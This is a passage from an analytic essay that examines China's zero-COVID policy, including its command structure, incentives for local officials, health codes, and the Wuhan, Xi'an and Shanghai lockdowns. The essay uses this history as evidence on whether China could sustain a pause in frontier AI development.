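# China's zero-COVID policy as evidence on whether it could sustain an AI development pause

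## What zero-COVID was and why it bears on AI restraint

From January 2020 to December 2022, China's zero-COVID policy was to end every chain of COVID-19 infection in the country instead of accepting some spread. The policy covered 1.4 billion people, and enforcement could be severe. In the spring of 2022, the government kept Shanghai's 25 million residents at home for about two months. The country's top leaders reaffirmed the policy on 10 November 2022, but the government dropped most of it on 7 December and the rest by 8 January 2023.

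The Chinese state was able to confine one of the largest cities in the world, yet it gave up the whole zero-COVID policy within weeks of promising to keep it. How that happened matters to anyone who wants governments to halt or cap the development of advanced AI for years. China is one of the countries that would have to hold back, and zero-COVID is a recent case of its leaders imposing a very burdensome restraint on their own society and keeping it up for years.

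### Ending outbreaks instead of slowing them

Many governments in 2020 aimed only to slow the virus. They accepted some transmission but tried to keep the number of patients below what their hospitals could treat ("flattening the curve"). *Reflections on the dynamic zero-COVID policy in China* describes this approach, "living with COVID", as setting a target for community transmission and restricting activity until the country meets it. China's target was zero. According to *Optimizing the dynamic zero-COVID policy in China*, the authorities imposed restrictions on a place when cases appeared there and kept them until it had no documented cases left.

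From August 2021, when the faster-spreading Delta variant was causing outbreaks, officials called the policy "dynamic zero-COVID" or "dynamic clearing". The policy was still zero-COVID, but with the new name officials admitted that outbreaks would keep starting. Liang Wannian, who led the National Health Commission's expert group on the epidemic, said that China could not prevent every new domestic infection but claimed that it could stamp out each cluster quickly (Wang 2022, *Zero-COVID policy keeps pandemic under control*). Planners hoped to end each outbreak within one or two of the virus's maximum incubation periods, or two to four weeks.

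An outbreak shrinks only while the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is below one. If the number is two, ten cases lead to twenty, then forty, then eighty, but if it is one half, ten cases lead to five, then two or three, and the outbreak dies out. China used lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine to bring the number below one.

A government that only wants to slow the virus can tolerate a reproduction number slightly above one for a while. Under zero-COVID, Chinese officials had to push the number below one wherever the virus appeared, hold it there until the last chain of infection broke, and do the same again whenever a traveller or a frozen shipment brought the virus back. *Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy* counts 101 separate outbreaks, from the original strain to Omicron, that the authorities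 cleared before 31 May 2022.

### The chain of command

The Chinese Communist Party directs the government at every level, and together they form a single hierarchy, the party-state. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, heads this hierarchy and chairs the Politburo Standing Committee, which set the direction of epidemic policy. The committee had seven members at the time, according to DW's *China vows to maintain Xi's 'unswerving zero-COVID' approach* (2022). Xi chaired fourteen of its meetings on the epidemic in the first months of 2020, according to a white paper that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued that June and China Daily published.

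The State Council turned the committee's decisions into rules through its Joint Prevention and Control Mechanism, which brought the ministries together. The Mechanism wrote the guidelines and moved medical teams and supplies around the country. It also checked on the provinces. At a briefing on 29 December 2021, the State Council (2021) announced that fifteen inspection teams were going to all 31 provinces for the holiday season.

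Each province, city and county had an emergency command run by its own leading Party and government officials. Within cities, orders went down to subdistrict offices and then to residents' committees, neighbourhood bodies that are self-governing in law but Party-led in practice. Most people encountered the policy at this level. According to the white paper, community workers went door to door checking on residents' health, and in Wuhan they guarded the gates of housing compounds around the clock and bought groceries for the people inside. They relied on grid management, which divides a city into small cells, each with staff who monitor the residents and report on them.

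The white paper also asserts that local authorities carried out every central decision. This is government self-praise and deserves less weight. But at least in late 2021, central officials publicly complained of too much obedience. On 18 December, a spokesman at another State Council briefing (2021) warned against one-size-fits-all controls and against each level of government adding its own restrictions to those from above. *Battle to Survive* (Guo and Grépin, 2024) gives an example from the following spring. The centre required people arriving from abroad to spend 14 days in quarantine and 7 under monitoring, while the city of Shenyang required 28 days of each.

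### How local officials gained and lost

Campaign-style mobilization largely explains why a city would double a quarantine that was already long. In such a campaign, the leadership temporarily goes outside normal routine and concentrates officials, money and political pressure on one goal. In ordinary years a mayor answers for growth, schools, pollution and much else. Official language in 2020 marked the COVID response as an exception. China Daily's *China's fight against COVID-19* (2020) refers to a "people's war" and a "wartime pandemic command system". An article in The Diplomat (2022) argues that during such a campaign superiors judge local officials on a single measure. That measure leaves out closed shops and missed hospital appointments, so officials lose nothing by causing them.

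The measure mattered because of how Chinese officials are promoted. Each level of government appoints the officials of the level below, and Guo and Grépin describe the result as a promotion tournament in which only the winners of one round may enter the next. In their simplified example, 7.5 percent of township mayors can rise to county magistrate and 11.7 percent of those magistrates to city mayor, so fewer than one township mayor in a hundred becomes a city mayor. A conspicuous outbreak could end an official's chances of promotion and sometimes led to the official's removal. In June 2020, the deputy head of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, lost his post after an outbreak of 283 cases.

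More than 3,000 officials in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, were sanctioned in 2020 for failures of epidemic control, according to an interview with Xingyu Qian of Chongqing University in the International Sociological Association's *Topic of the Month, August 2025* (2025). Qian thinks fear of sanctions may have driven enforcement more than hope of promotion did.

To estimate the effect, Guo and Grépin collected 131 reports of such punishments in national state media between May 2020 and September 2022, grouped them into eight clusters in time, and checked whether provinces tightened their controls when a cluster began. They measured the controls with an Oxford University index that scores the strictness of containment from 0 to 100. The most telling evidence comes from provinces where no official had yet been punished. When the cluster at the end of December 2020 began, the index in those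 provinces immediately rose by about 3 points, and excluding provinces with new outbreaks did not change the result. Officials there seem to have been frightened by the punishment of their colleagues elsewhere.

This evidence warrants caution. A statistically clear immediate rise followed only three of the eight clusters, and neither of the two that began in 2022. In the provinces where the punishments took place, controls tightened after only 29 of the 56, though another 14 came when controls were already at their peak. *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy* (Gong, Yan and Zhao, 2023) uses different data and gives better support for the general idea. It compares the leaders of Chinese cities and finds that those with stronger promotion incentives reacted more strongly to new cases.

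Officials had more incentive to tighten controls than to help people live under them. When the December 2020 cluster began, Guo and Grépin's index of economic support (income payments, debt relief) fell by about 7 points in the same provinces that were tightening controls. None of the punishments in their data was for failing to help people through a lockdown. Beijing later began to publicly shame cities for excessive measures, but it kept punishing others for doing too little. The virologist Jin Dongyan told the South China Morning Post that local officials could lose their posts either way (*Why China’s local officials will remain caught in zero-Covid ‘paradox’*).

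Zero-COVID lasted a long time for a mobilization campaign. By Guo and Grépin's count, 27 of the 31 provinces had public events cancelled for more than 900 of the roughly 1,000 days between January 2020 and September 2022. The Diplomat's *China's Risky Revival of Mao-Era Grassroots Mobilization Methods* (2022) may still be right that this kind of mobilization is useful in a crisis but is not a long-term way to run a country.

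### Timeline

- 23 January 2020: The government stopped travel out of Wuhan, where the epidemic had begun.
- 8 April 2020: Wuhan reopened after 76 days.
- August 2021: The policy entered its "dynamic zero" stage, in response to Delta.
- April and May 2022: Shanghai was under lockdown, during the Omicron wave.
- 10 November 2022: The Standing Committee called for "tenaciously pursuing the dynamic zero-COVID policy", in the words of Xinhua's *Standing Committee of Political Bureau of CPC Central Committee discusses optimizing COVID-19* (2022), and approved twenty adjustments to it.
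- 7 December 2022: A ten-point notice ended the policy in practice. As China Daily's *China optimizes COVID-19 policies* (2022) sets out, it let most people with mild infections stay at home and freed most public places from checking test results or health codes, the phone-based colour ratings that had decided who could travel or enter a building.
- 8 January 2023: The government downgraded its management of the disease from category A to category B. This ended quarantine for arrivals, the isolation of cases and the tracing of their contacts, according to China Daily's *China downgrades COVID management* (2022).

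Few outsiders could have predicted December's policy from November's. *Full Text & Analysis*, in the newsletter Pekingnology, asked whether the twenty measures were a turning point and reported that Beijing insisted it was neither relaxing controls nor opening up. A week after the meeting, *China* (2022), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, still described the changes as moderate adjustments.

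### Capacity and persistence

In an AI development pause, a government or treaty would halt or cap training or research that would produce more capable frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the work that leads to their successors. Most proposals would cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The resemblance to zero-COVID is limited, but both policies impose a burden every day they last, and the benefit of both is that a harm does not happen.

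A long restraint like this depends on state capacity and persistence. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Here, that means finding and stopping people who break the rule in every province, through officials who have their own careers to think about. Persistence means that leaders keep choosing the restraint for years, even as its burdens grow and the reasons for it change. A government with plenty of capacity may still stop because its leaders change their minds. Capacity may also fall short while leaders remain determined, if what they are suppressing spreads faster than their inspectors can contain it.

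China may have ended zero-COVID in December 2022 because Omicron had become too infectious for any enforcement to contain, or because its leaders could have carried on and preferred not to. If containment had become impossible, the question for AI is whether something comparable could happen there, such as the discovery of a training method that needs far less compute and is far easier to hide. If the leaders preferred to stop, the question is how long their patience would last, and better inspection would not have helped. Both explanations can be true, because a faster-spreading virus requires stricter measures to get the reproduction number below one, and at some point leaders are no longer willing to impose them.

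There were good reasons to expect zero-COVID to last. In *China's Faltering "Zero COVID" Policy*, an April report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Mark and Schuman (2022) argued that the Party had tied its credibility to the policy, so that any outbreak counted as a failure of the Party itself. They argued that this had made the policy entrenched and inflexible, but they also thought that new variants had strained it past the breaking point. Despite its entrenchment, the policy ended almost eight months later.

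One episode can show how a mechanism works, as the punishments show how pressure at the top of a hierarchy reaches a housing compound. It can also refute a general claim. Zero-COVID showed that a modern government could keep heavy restrictions on more than a billion people for longer than a few months, and that the Party could drop a policy on which it had staked its reputation. But one episode is not enough to establish a probability. Suppose one observer had put the chance of Chinese leaders abandoning a costly restraint within three years at 80 percent, and another at 50 percent. Zero-COVID ended after two years and ten and a half months, which favours the first observer by odds of only 8 to 5. If they had been predicting over two years instead, the same episode would have counted as a case in which the restraint lasted.

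## 2020 and 2021: how the controls were built and why they were affordable

### The concealment in Wuhan

By the end of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan and a laboratory in Guangzhou had good evidence that a new coronavirus was causing pneumonia. The public did not learn until 20 January that the virus spread from person to person. Officials caused much of the delay by not reporting everything they knew.

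After the 2003 epidemic of SARS, which a related coronavirus caused, the Chinese government set up a network in which hospitals could enter cases of infectious disease directly, so that Beijing would see them at once. Dali Yang, a political scientist who wrote a book on the COVID outbreak, told Peaple (2024) it was "truly shocking" that nobody used the network to report the first COVID cases. Gao Fu, the head of China's national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak from social media late on 30 December 2019.

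That same day, Wuhan's health commission had asked hospitals for their cases of unexplained pneumonia and demanded secrecy. On 1 January the city's police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for saying that the disease was SARS or something like it, and state television broadcast the news a day later. These dates come from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), a timeline adapted from Yang's book.

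The way officials counted cases also made the outbreak look smaller. Most of the first known patients had a connection to the Huanan seafood market, so investigators made exposure to the market part of the case definition. From 4 January, only patients with that exposure could transfer to the hospital handling the outbreak. The definition left out most of the patients who had never been near the market, and they were the best evidence of spread between people. Zhang Jixian, a Wuhan doctor, had reported seven patients on 29 December, and the first three were a family with no known link to the market. According to Yang, some leading experts wanted a narrow definition because it was flu season and a wider one would have required too many tests.

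Yang attributes the silence mainly to incentives. Wuhan had just hosted the World Military Games and wanted to boost its economy. The city and the province were about to hold their annual political meetings, a time when officials want good news in the papers. Hospitals did not want to admit that their own doctors were catching the disease. He thinks nobody needed to give an explicit order. The structure of the health system also contributed to the silence, because local disease control centres answer to the health commission of their own city or province and not to the national centre. On 9 January a Wuhan hospital did enter two cases in the national network and received confirmation, but the cases then disappeared from the system.

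The central government also kept quiet. On 1 January an official of the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its data on the outbreak. On 14 January the commission's head held a secret teleconference with provincial officials. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the commission told them that a pandemic was likely but did not warn the public for six more days. By 20 January more than 3,000 people had caught the virus.

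The Chinese government reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization early. But in mid-January the commission was still telling the organization that the risk of sustained spread between people was low, while sending the provinces 63 pages of confidential instructions to act on within five hours. Fox News noted that the government has repeatedly denied suppressing information and says it reported the outbreak immediately.

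By 19 January, Wuhan's authorities and the National Health Commission were preparing to blame each other. Both announced that they had done well, but Wuhan's authorities said they had acted under the commission's leadership, and the commission said the main responsibility lay with the local authorities.

Any restraint Beijing wants to enforce nationwide has this weakness, because the leadership can act only on what it hears, and the officials who learn of a problem first may have good reasons to keep quiet.

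### The Wuhan lockdown

On the evening of 20 January, the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan said on state television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected 14 medical staff. That day the State Council placed the disease in category B of the infectious disease law but ordered the measures meant for category A. The government ended this arrangement in January 2023.

On the afternoon of 22 January, Xi approved closing all exits from Wuhan and the rest of Hubei. At about half past two the next morning, Wuhan, a city of 11 million, announced that it would close at ten. Roughly 500,000 people left between the announcement and the closure.

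Closing the exits protected other provinces, but it did little to stop the virus inside the city. Confining people to their homes helped more, although an infected person could still infect the family. On 2 February, Wuhan therefore began moving four groups into separate facilities: confirmed patients, suspected patients, people with a fever who might be carrying the virus, and close contacts of known cases. Three days later the city opened two temporary hospitals, one with 1,600 beds in a convention centre and one with 800 in a sports stadium.

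Wuhan could not have staffed all this alone. By 11 February, 1,103 of its own health workers had caught the virus. The State Council Information Office's June 2020 white paper, *Fighting Covid-19*, reports that the rest of the country and the armed forces sent 42,600 medical workers and 965 public health workers to Hubei, in 346 teams. Yang gives 344 teams and more than 44,000 health workers. Nineteen provinces were also each paired with Hubei cities outside Wuhan.

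The other provinces could spare these medical workers because their own outbreaks were small and shrinking. By 14 February, new cases outside Hubei had fallen for ten days in a row. The party-state showed it could concentrate medical staff from across the country on one city, but it would have had far fewer to send to each if ten cities had needed them at once.

On 18 March the authorities reported no new domestic cases for the first time. By the end of May, the mainland had officially recorded 83,017 cases and 4,634 deaths.

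### From one positive test to release

After Wuhan, local governments used similar methods on a smaller scale whenever the virus came back. *Old Regime, New Tech* (Liu, 2021) describes how this worked in Guangzhou, where an outbreak began in May 2021. Other cities followed much the same sequence, though details differed.

The response began with a positive test, often from a patient who had come to a clinic with a fever. Police and health workers then traced where the patient had been and looked for close contacts and, by 2021, secondary contacts, the people whom the close contacts had met. The patient went to hospital and the close contacts to a central quarantine facility, usually a hotel. Guangzhou also gave a yellow health code to everyone who had passed through certain areas. They needed three negative tests in a row over two days before their codes became green again.

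Meanwhile, the city sealed the places where cases had appeared. A housing compound became a medium-risk zone after one case, and a high-risk zone after more than ten cases in 14 days or two clusters. Residents could not leave their homes, all businesses closed, and people ordered food online or received it from the government. Teams of a police officer, a medical worker and a volunteer visited every household to take swabs and check that people were staying in. After Guangzhou found six local cases on 3 June, it confined 140,000 people, or about 23,000 for each case.

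Testing then spread outwards from the sealed compounds, sometimes to the whole city. In July 2021, Nanjing tested its population seven times. It carried out 40 million tests and found 233 infections, or one for about every 170,000 tests. Officials needed to find infected people and also to confirm that they had missed nobody, which took more than one round because a newly infected person can still test negative. Testing also spread the virus in Yangzhou, near Nanjing, where at least 50 people caught it while queueing at a testing station.

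A lockdown ended once the area had no new cases, which could take weeks. In the summer of 2021, hundreds of residents of one Yangzhou neighbourhood protested after three weeks of lockdown, according to an article in The Diplomat that September. They complained that the government's food deliveries were late and overpriced, and that the vegetables were rotten.

These controls depended on acting quickly while there were few cases. With six cases, a city can find nearly everyone who might have caught the virus and isolate them before they pass it on. Once there are thousands of cases a day, the tracers fall behind, and the only measure left is to keep everyone at home.

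### The health code

The health code let local governments restrict some people's movements without locking everyone down. *When Grid Meets Web*, a study of digital control in Chinese neighbourhoods, traces it to software that Tencent and Alibaba already used for their own employees, although the official story credits a police officer in Hangzhou. Shenzhen, where Tencent is based, introduced a health code on 9 February 2020, and Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, followed two days later. Both codes ran inside apps that most people already had on their phones.

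To obtain a code, a user entered an identity number, an address, recent travel and any symptoms. The system combined these answers with the phone's location, public transport records and the codes the user had scanned at building entrances. Local governments added their own data, such as where confirmed cases were concentrated. The system then assigned a colour. Green allowed free movement, yellow normally meant a week of isolation at home, and red meant two weeks of compulsory quarantine.

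Shops needed almost no equipment to check health codes. A shop printed a QR code on half a sheet of paper and taped it to the door. Customers scanned it with their phones, and an employee checked the colour of their health code. The scan also left a record that tracers could use if someone in the shop later tested positive. No law clearly required people to have a health code, but without one they could not take a bus or enter a supermarket.

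The contact-tracing apps that Google and Apple supported in other countries used Bluetooth to warn people who had probably been close to a patient. The Chinese codes used much rougher information. In Chengdu, the system flagged anyone whose phone had spent more than ten minutes in the same 800-by-800-metre square as an infected person's phone during the previous 14 days. Zhao (2024), in *Between Cohesion and Control*, reports from fieldwork in the city that after a patient tested positive on 3 November 2021, about 82,000 people received messages over the next few days that their codes had turned yellow. Most of them can never have met a patient, since a square of that size may hold several apartment towers and a metro station. The authorities accepted a very large number of false alarms to miss few infections.

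The code was also fragmented. By March 2020, cities and provinces had developed almost a hundred versions. The State Council had announced a national code in February, but by the end of March its platform on Tencent's WeChat offered only seven of the provincial codes. Travellers had to download a new app when they arrived somewhere else. An official in Hangzhou's data bureau admitted that the obstacle was less the technology than local departments, which did not want to give up data that gave them power.

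Officials could also change the rules. Alibaba's engineers altered the algorithm at the request of Suzhou officials so that the city could track particular groups of residents. In 2022 a Chinese news outlet compared 98 places and found no clear rule for when a code turned yellow. This discretion made abuse easy, as when officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to protesting bank customers that year.

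### How much of the work people did

Liu argues that foreign observers gave the technology too much credit. The software was simple and cheap, but it relied on a large and expensive staff. China Daily counted about 4 million community workers in some 650,000 urban and rural communities, or about six per community and one for every 350 people in the country. This excludes police, medical staff and volunteers. Guangzhou alone deployed 60,000 police officers and more than 10,000 of the three-person teams in the first month of its 2021 outbreak.

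Grid management gave this workforce its structure. A typical grid covers about 10,000 square metres, a little more than a football pitch, and has its own staff. Cities had been setting up these grids since 2004, originally to settle disputes, deliver services and keep watch on residents. By the end of 2016, 93 percent of communities reported having them. Local governments therefore already had the system in place when the National Health Commission ordered them to use it, within a day of the Wuhan lockdown.

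Zhao describes the work of Qin (a pseudonym), a grid employee in Chengdu. When someone arrived from a risky province, the arrival was recorded at the airport, station or motorway exit, and the city passed the record down to Qin. He then had 24 hours to phone the traveller, confirm the address, ask about the trip and decide whether the person needed to quarantine. If the address was wrong, he sent the record to another neighbourhood. The system could find travellers and start a countdown for each, but it could not detect lies or persuade anyone to stay at home.

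*When Grid Meets Web* gives the technology more weight than Liu does and argues that digital tools greatly extended what neighbourhoods could control. The two accounts are compatible. The codes produced long lists of people who might be infected, including many contacts whom grid staff would otherwise have learned of too late. Staff still had to follow up the people on those lists, such as the holders of the 82,000 yellow codes.

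The staff had little legal power. Residents' committees and subdistricts had no authority to seal a compound or force their way into a home, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, acknowledged early in the epidemic that grid workers could not legally command residents. People who refused still risked police action. In July 2021, a 64-year-old woman travelled from Nanjing to Yangzhou, did not report to the neighbourhood committee and visited restaurants and mahjong rooms while infected. Yangzhou's police detained her on suspicion of obstructing disease control. One of the city's subdistricts offered rewards of up to 100 yuan for reporting neighbours who had skipped a test.

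With one worker for every 350 people, the authorities could not have compelled everyone. Zhao found many residents who volunteered because they thought they owed something to their neighbours. In one Chengdu community, the Party secretary could draw on 200 to 300 volunteers, but some were employees of state-owned companies that had orders to send them, so it is hard to separate goodwill from pressure.

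### Punishing outbreaks

The first dismissals came while the epidemic in Hubei was still growing. Liu reports that on 2 February 2020 the provincial newspaper *Hubei Daily* announced, without giving specific reasons, that 337 officials had been punished for failures in epidemic prevention and that six of them had lost their jobs. The deputy head of Beijing's Fengtai district was removed in June. The Delta variant spread to Guangzhou in late May 2021 and to seventeen other provinces by July. In early August, the authorities announced more than seventy dismissals or reviews of officials' conduct in response.

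These punishments changed what local officials had to fear. In December 2019, Wuhan officials had reason to fear that reporting an outbreak would disrupt the political season, but by 2021 an official could lose a career for missing one. Punishment for outbreaks could also have tempted officials to hide them again, and the central government issued strict rules against late or incomplete reporting. Even without these rules, hiding cases had probably become harder, because routine tests and checks on travellers were likely to detect a concealed outbreak when it reached another city.

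Officials were much safer doing too much than too little. In the summer of 2021, Beijing cut flights, trains and road links from more than twenty cities, so even people with green codes could not enter from there. When Xiamen found a few cases that August, Guangzhou demanded a recent negative test from travellers who came from low-risk parts of Xiamen. A friend of Liu's complied, but several levels of the Guangzhou police tracked his phone, called him and made him take another test. This went beyond Guangzhou's published rules, which were already stricter than the central government's.

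Some of the harshest measures came from weaker local governments. Ruili, a small city on the border with Myanmar, had few administrative and medical resources and a constant risk of imported cases. By August 2021 it had locked down its main urban areas four times, for twenty days each time, and 200,000 people could leave home only to queue for tests. One boy born in January 2020 had already taken 59 tests. His father said he had lost his job because of the closures. Another resident filled in several forms to get food and received one pound of rice.

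Nanjing, a rich provincial capital, could bring in medical staff from other cities in its province, while Ruili relied more on keeping people indoors. The severity of a lockdown is therefore a poor measure of state capacity. A government that can trace contacts quickly and deliver food needs to confine fewer people, while a weaker one may lock down everybody because it has few other options.

### Growth and public support

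Ruili was unusual. After the spring of 2020, most outbreaks were small and local, and by 2021 most people in China had long been back at work. They still had to scan codes and put up with sudden travel rules, but few were under lockdown at any one time.

China's official growth figures were good in both years. By the National Bureau of Statistics' final estimates, the economy grew by 2.2 percent in 2020 (National Bureau of Statistics, 2021) and 8.4 percent in 2021 (National Bureau of Statistics, 2022). The bureau had first announced 2.3 and 8.1 percent. When its head presented the 2020 figure, he said that China was expected to be the only major economy to have grown that year (Zhou, 2021, *China's economy up by 2.3% in 2020, says NBS*).

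Growth in 2021 looks stronger than it was because 2020 began with the country shut down. The final figures for the two years average about 5.3 percent a year. Trade contributed a good deal, since factories that stayed open could sell to the rest of the world. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2022) shows that exports of goods rose by 21.2 percent in 2021, measured in yuan, and attributes 1.7 percentage points of the year's growth to net exports.

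According to the same document, however, passenger journeys in 2021 were 14.1 percent below even those of 2020. Rail and air travel rose, but road journeys fell by about a quarter, perhaps partly because of local travel rules. Economic growth also weakened during the year, falling to 4 percent in the last quarter according to the State Council of China, and the statistics bureau warned of shrinking demand and worsening expectations.

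Still, for two years the leaders did not have to choose between suppressing the virus and running the economy. Locking down Ruili was terrible for its residents but barely affected national output. The period is therefore of limited use for judging whether China could sustain an AI development pause. It provides good evidence that the party-state could enforce heavy restrictions, but only weak evidence that its leaders would maintain them, because the cost to the national economy was still small.

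People in China could see the benefit by comparing their low case numbers with the rising death tolls in Europe and the United States. The 2021 article in The Diplomat argues that this comparison, along with memories of SARS, persuaded many that strict lockdowns were the only way to contain the virus. Some took pride in staying home as their part in a national struggle.

In February 2020, the death of Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom the police had reprimanded for sharing information about the virus, caused widespread anger, as people realized they could have had his warning weeks earlier. The government regained public support by ending the outbreak. Zhao found that Chengdu residents had generally been very supportive at the start, and that success in 2020 created considerable goodwill towards neighbourhood organizations. But her fieldwork began in August 2021, so her findings about the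 first year partly reflect how people remembered it.

Survey evidence is limited. *When Grid Meets Web* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 Chinese citizens that a think-tank researcher published in September 2020. More than 90 percent expressed high confidence in the health code system and hoped it would remain in use after the epidemic. The researcher's social media post has since disappeared.

This result should be read with caution. The survey question was about the code, and someone might trust the code and still object to a lockdown. The survey was also done at a favorable time, when China had few cases and had not yet been through the repeated closures of 2021. People who know that criticism can lead to a police visit may not tell a stranger what they think. Censorship also shapes opinions by keeping people from hearing about lockdowns that went badly elsewhere. Still, the result fits what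 Zhao saw and what The Diplomat describes. Most people probably did support the policy in 2020, though this survey isn't enough to tell whether the share was 90 percent or 65 percent.

### Delta and the question of an exit

The Delta outbreaks of mid-2021 showed that the virus would keep coming back. The authorities suppressed each of them, but with great effort. Local officials had little reason to relax even after the policy's wording changed to "dynamic clearing", which in principle meant that an outbreak no longer counted as a failure. On 12 August the Party's discipline commission was still publicizing its stronger supervision of epidemic control and its efforts to hold officials responsible.

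The government credited its record to the "phenomenal leadership of the Communist Party" and saw it as proof of China's "institutional superiority" over liberal democracies. By the end of 2021 it could point to economic growth, a very low official death toll, and control of even the Delta variant.

The Diplomat's article on the same summer agreed that few governments could mobilize people as the Party had, but argued that such a mobilization could not go on indefinitely, because people accept sacrifices for a shared goal and success had made the goal less urgent. A few dozen cases in a distant city did not frighten people as the outbreak in Wuhan had, so more of them asked why they should lose three weeks' income. In Yangzhou, some residents suspected that officials were profiting from the food deliveries. The city also reopened a neighbourhood where officials lived before it reopened others,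 and a rumour spread that it had done so to let their children leave in time to study abroad. The article did not establish that either claim was true, but both damaged trust.

Some experts in China had begun to say publicly that the country would need another approach. On 29 July 2021 Zhang Wenhong, a prominent infectious disease specialist in Shanghai, wrote that most of his colleagues around the world expected the virus to stay and that people would have to learn to live with it. A few days later Gao Qiang, a former health minister, replied on the *People's Daily* website that coexistence was impossible and that China would "terminate the virus".

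The serious gap in Gao's position was that the policy had no natural end unless the virus disappeared everywhere. China could end every outbreak on its own territory, but not the pandemic in other countries, so each new arrival could start another outbreak. At some point, the leaders would have to decide to let the virus spread, and they would need to prepare for that, above all by vaccinating the elderly.

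In the summer of 2021, China's leaders still had time to prepare for an exit, and the public largely trusted them. But discussing an exit openly was becoming risky. Online critics called Zhang a race traitor, and he went silent for a long time. In Jiangxi province, police detained a teacher for 15 days over a post that supported him.

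## December 2021 to June 2022: Omicron, Xi'an and Shanghai

In late December 2021 the authorities locked down Xi'an, a city of about 13 million people, to end an outbreak of Delta. It was the largest single-city lockdown since Wuhan's, and as in Wuhan, people with other illnesses struggled to get medical care. Dali Yang, in a chapter of Henry's *Party Watch Annual Report 2022*, counts this among the mistakes that Shanghai later repeated.

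Xi'an relied heavily on the property management companies that run its housing compounds. In *What Made China's Citywide Lockdowns Possible (and how did they backfire)?*, an essay for Harvard's Fairbank Center, Zhang and Xu report that district governments gave these companies some government duties but for a while did not give their staff permits to travel through the city. The authorities still penalized some of the companies when the virus spread in their compounds.

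Xi'an, a provincial capital with two years of experience controlling COVID, cleared its outbreak only by confining everyone in the city. Guangzhou had stopped the same variant with tracing and local closures. Three months after Xi'an's outbreak, China's leaders had to decide whether to confine everyone in Shanghai to stop a variant that spread even faster.

### The Omicron calculation

How tight controls must be depends on the basic reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune and nobody took precautions. To shrink an outbreak, controls must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections.

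The review *The reproduction rate of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 different variants* gives a median reproduction number of 2.79 for the original virus, across twelve studies of China in early 2020. At that rate, 100 infected people would infect 279 others. The outbreak shrinks only if they infect fewer than 100, so controls must prevent at least 180 of the 279 infections, or about 64 percent. *Age-specific transmission dynamics under suppression control measures* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) estimates 7.9 for Omicron in Shanghai, even with the city's vaccinations. At that rate, 100 infected people would infect 790 others, and controls must prevent more than 690 of those infections, or about 87 percent.

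The table also includes figures for Delta and for BA.2, the Omicron strain that reached Shanghai. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) assume these figures in *Assessing the feasibility of sustaining SARS-CoV-2 local containment in China*.

| Virus | Basic reproduction number | Share of transmission to block |
|---|---|---|
| Original virus, median of twelve studies | 2.79 | 64% |
| Delta, Wang and colleagues | 6.4 | 84% |
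| Omicron BA.2 in Shanghai, Zhu and colleagues | 7.9 | 87% |
| Omicron BA.2, Wang and colleagues | 9.5 | 89% |

Estimates of Omicron's reproductive number vary a good deal. *The effective reproductive number of the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2* (Liu and Rocklöv, 2022) gives an average of 8.2 in its summary and 9.5 in its main text. The difference hardly matters here, because stopping Omicron from spreading would mean blocking 88 percent of transmission at the lower figure and 89 percent at the higher.

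A city could end an outbreak of the original virus while failing to prevent about 36 of every 100 infections, but with Omicron it could miss only about 13. Controls that blocked 70 percent of transmission would have lowered the original virus's reproduction number to 0.84 but Omicron's only to 2.4, so Omicron cases would still have more than doubled with each round of infection. Delta had already required blocking 84 percent of transmission, which helps explain why the outbreaks of 2021 took so much effort to contain.

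Omicron also left less time to trace contacts. *Transmission dynamics of COVID-19 among index case family clusters in Beijing, China* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found a median of six days between one person's first symptoms and those of the person they infected. Zhu and colleagues use an average of 3.5 days for Omicron. A team that took three days to find a patient's contacts would have reached most of them in time in 2020, but with Omicron many of them would already have been infecting others.

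The old routine had also begun with a patient who felt ill and went to a clinic. But Shanghai classed 94 percent of the 626,825 infections it reported by 1 June 2022 as asymptomatic.

Shanghai soon had too many cases for contact tracers to keep up. By 18 March, Yang reports, the city had found 17,875 close contacts and 49,140 secondary contacts, or about 45 people for each of the roughly 1,500 cases it had reported. On 30 March alone it reported 5,653 new infections. At the same ratio, tracers would have had to find about 250,000 people for that day's cases.

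Zhu and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 people in Shanghai had caught the virus by 28 March and that the city had missed 81 percent of them. With so many infections undetected, tracing could not stop 87 percent of transmission.

A lockdown avoids this problem because it cuts everyone's contacts, whether or not anyone knows who is infected. According to *The Effect of Strict Lockdown on Omicron SARS-CoV-2 Variant Transmission in Shanghai*, the city's reproduction number averaged about 1.8 both before and after it began closing high-risk neighbourhoods, and fell to 1.04 under the citywide lockdown. Mass testing probably inflated the March figures somewhat, because it found infections that would otherwise have gone unreported.

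It is less clear that the whole city had to close. Wang and colleagues simulated outbreaks that began with three infected people, running each set of controls 100 times. The controls that had worked before Omicron failed against BA.2. Adding more masks, more screening of workers and five rounds of district-wide testing contained it in only 4 of 100 runs. Also locking down the worst-hit areas and restricting movement elsewhere contained it in 83. But Wang and colleagues assumed that the authorities acted as soon as they found the first case, had test results within six hours and isolated people perfectly. Strict local restrictions at the beginning of March might have spared Shanghai the citywide lockdown, but by the end of the month it was too late to try them.

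### Shanghai's bet on targeted controls

Until March 2022, Shanghai was the model for zero-COVID with limited restrictions. It traced contacts and closed particular buildings, while other cities tested everybody after a few cases. *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccines in primary prevention against infections* notes that the city had several small outbreaks from the second half of 2020 onwards without much disruption to daily life.

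In early March, officials found Omicron cases scattered across Shanghai. Li Qiang, the city's Party secretary, called an emergency meeting on 8 March. The city closed selected compounds, hospitals and schools, and on 16 and 17 March it collected more than 14 million samples from over 7 million people.

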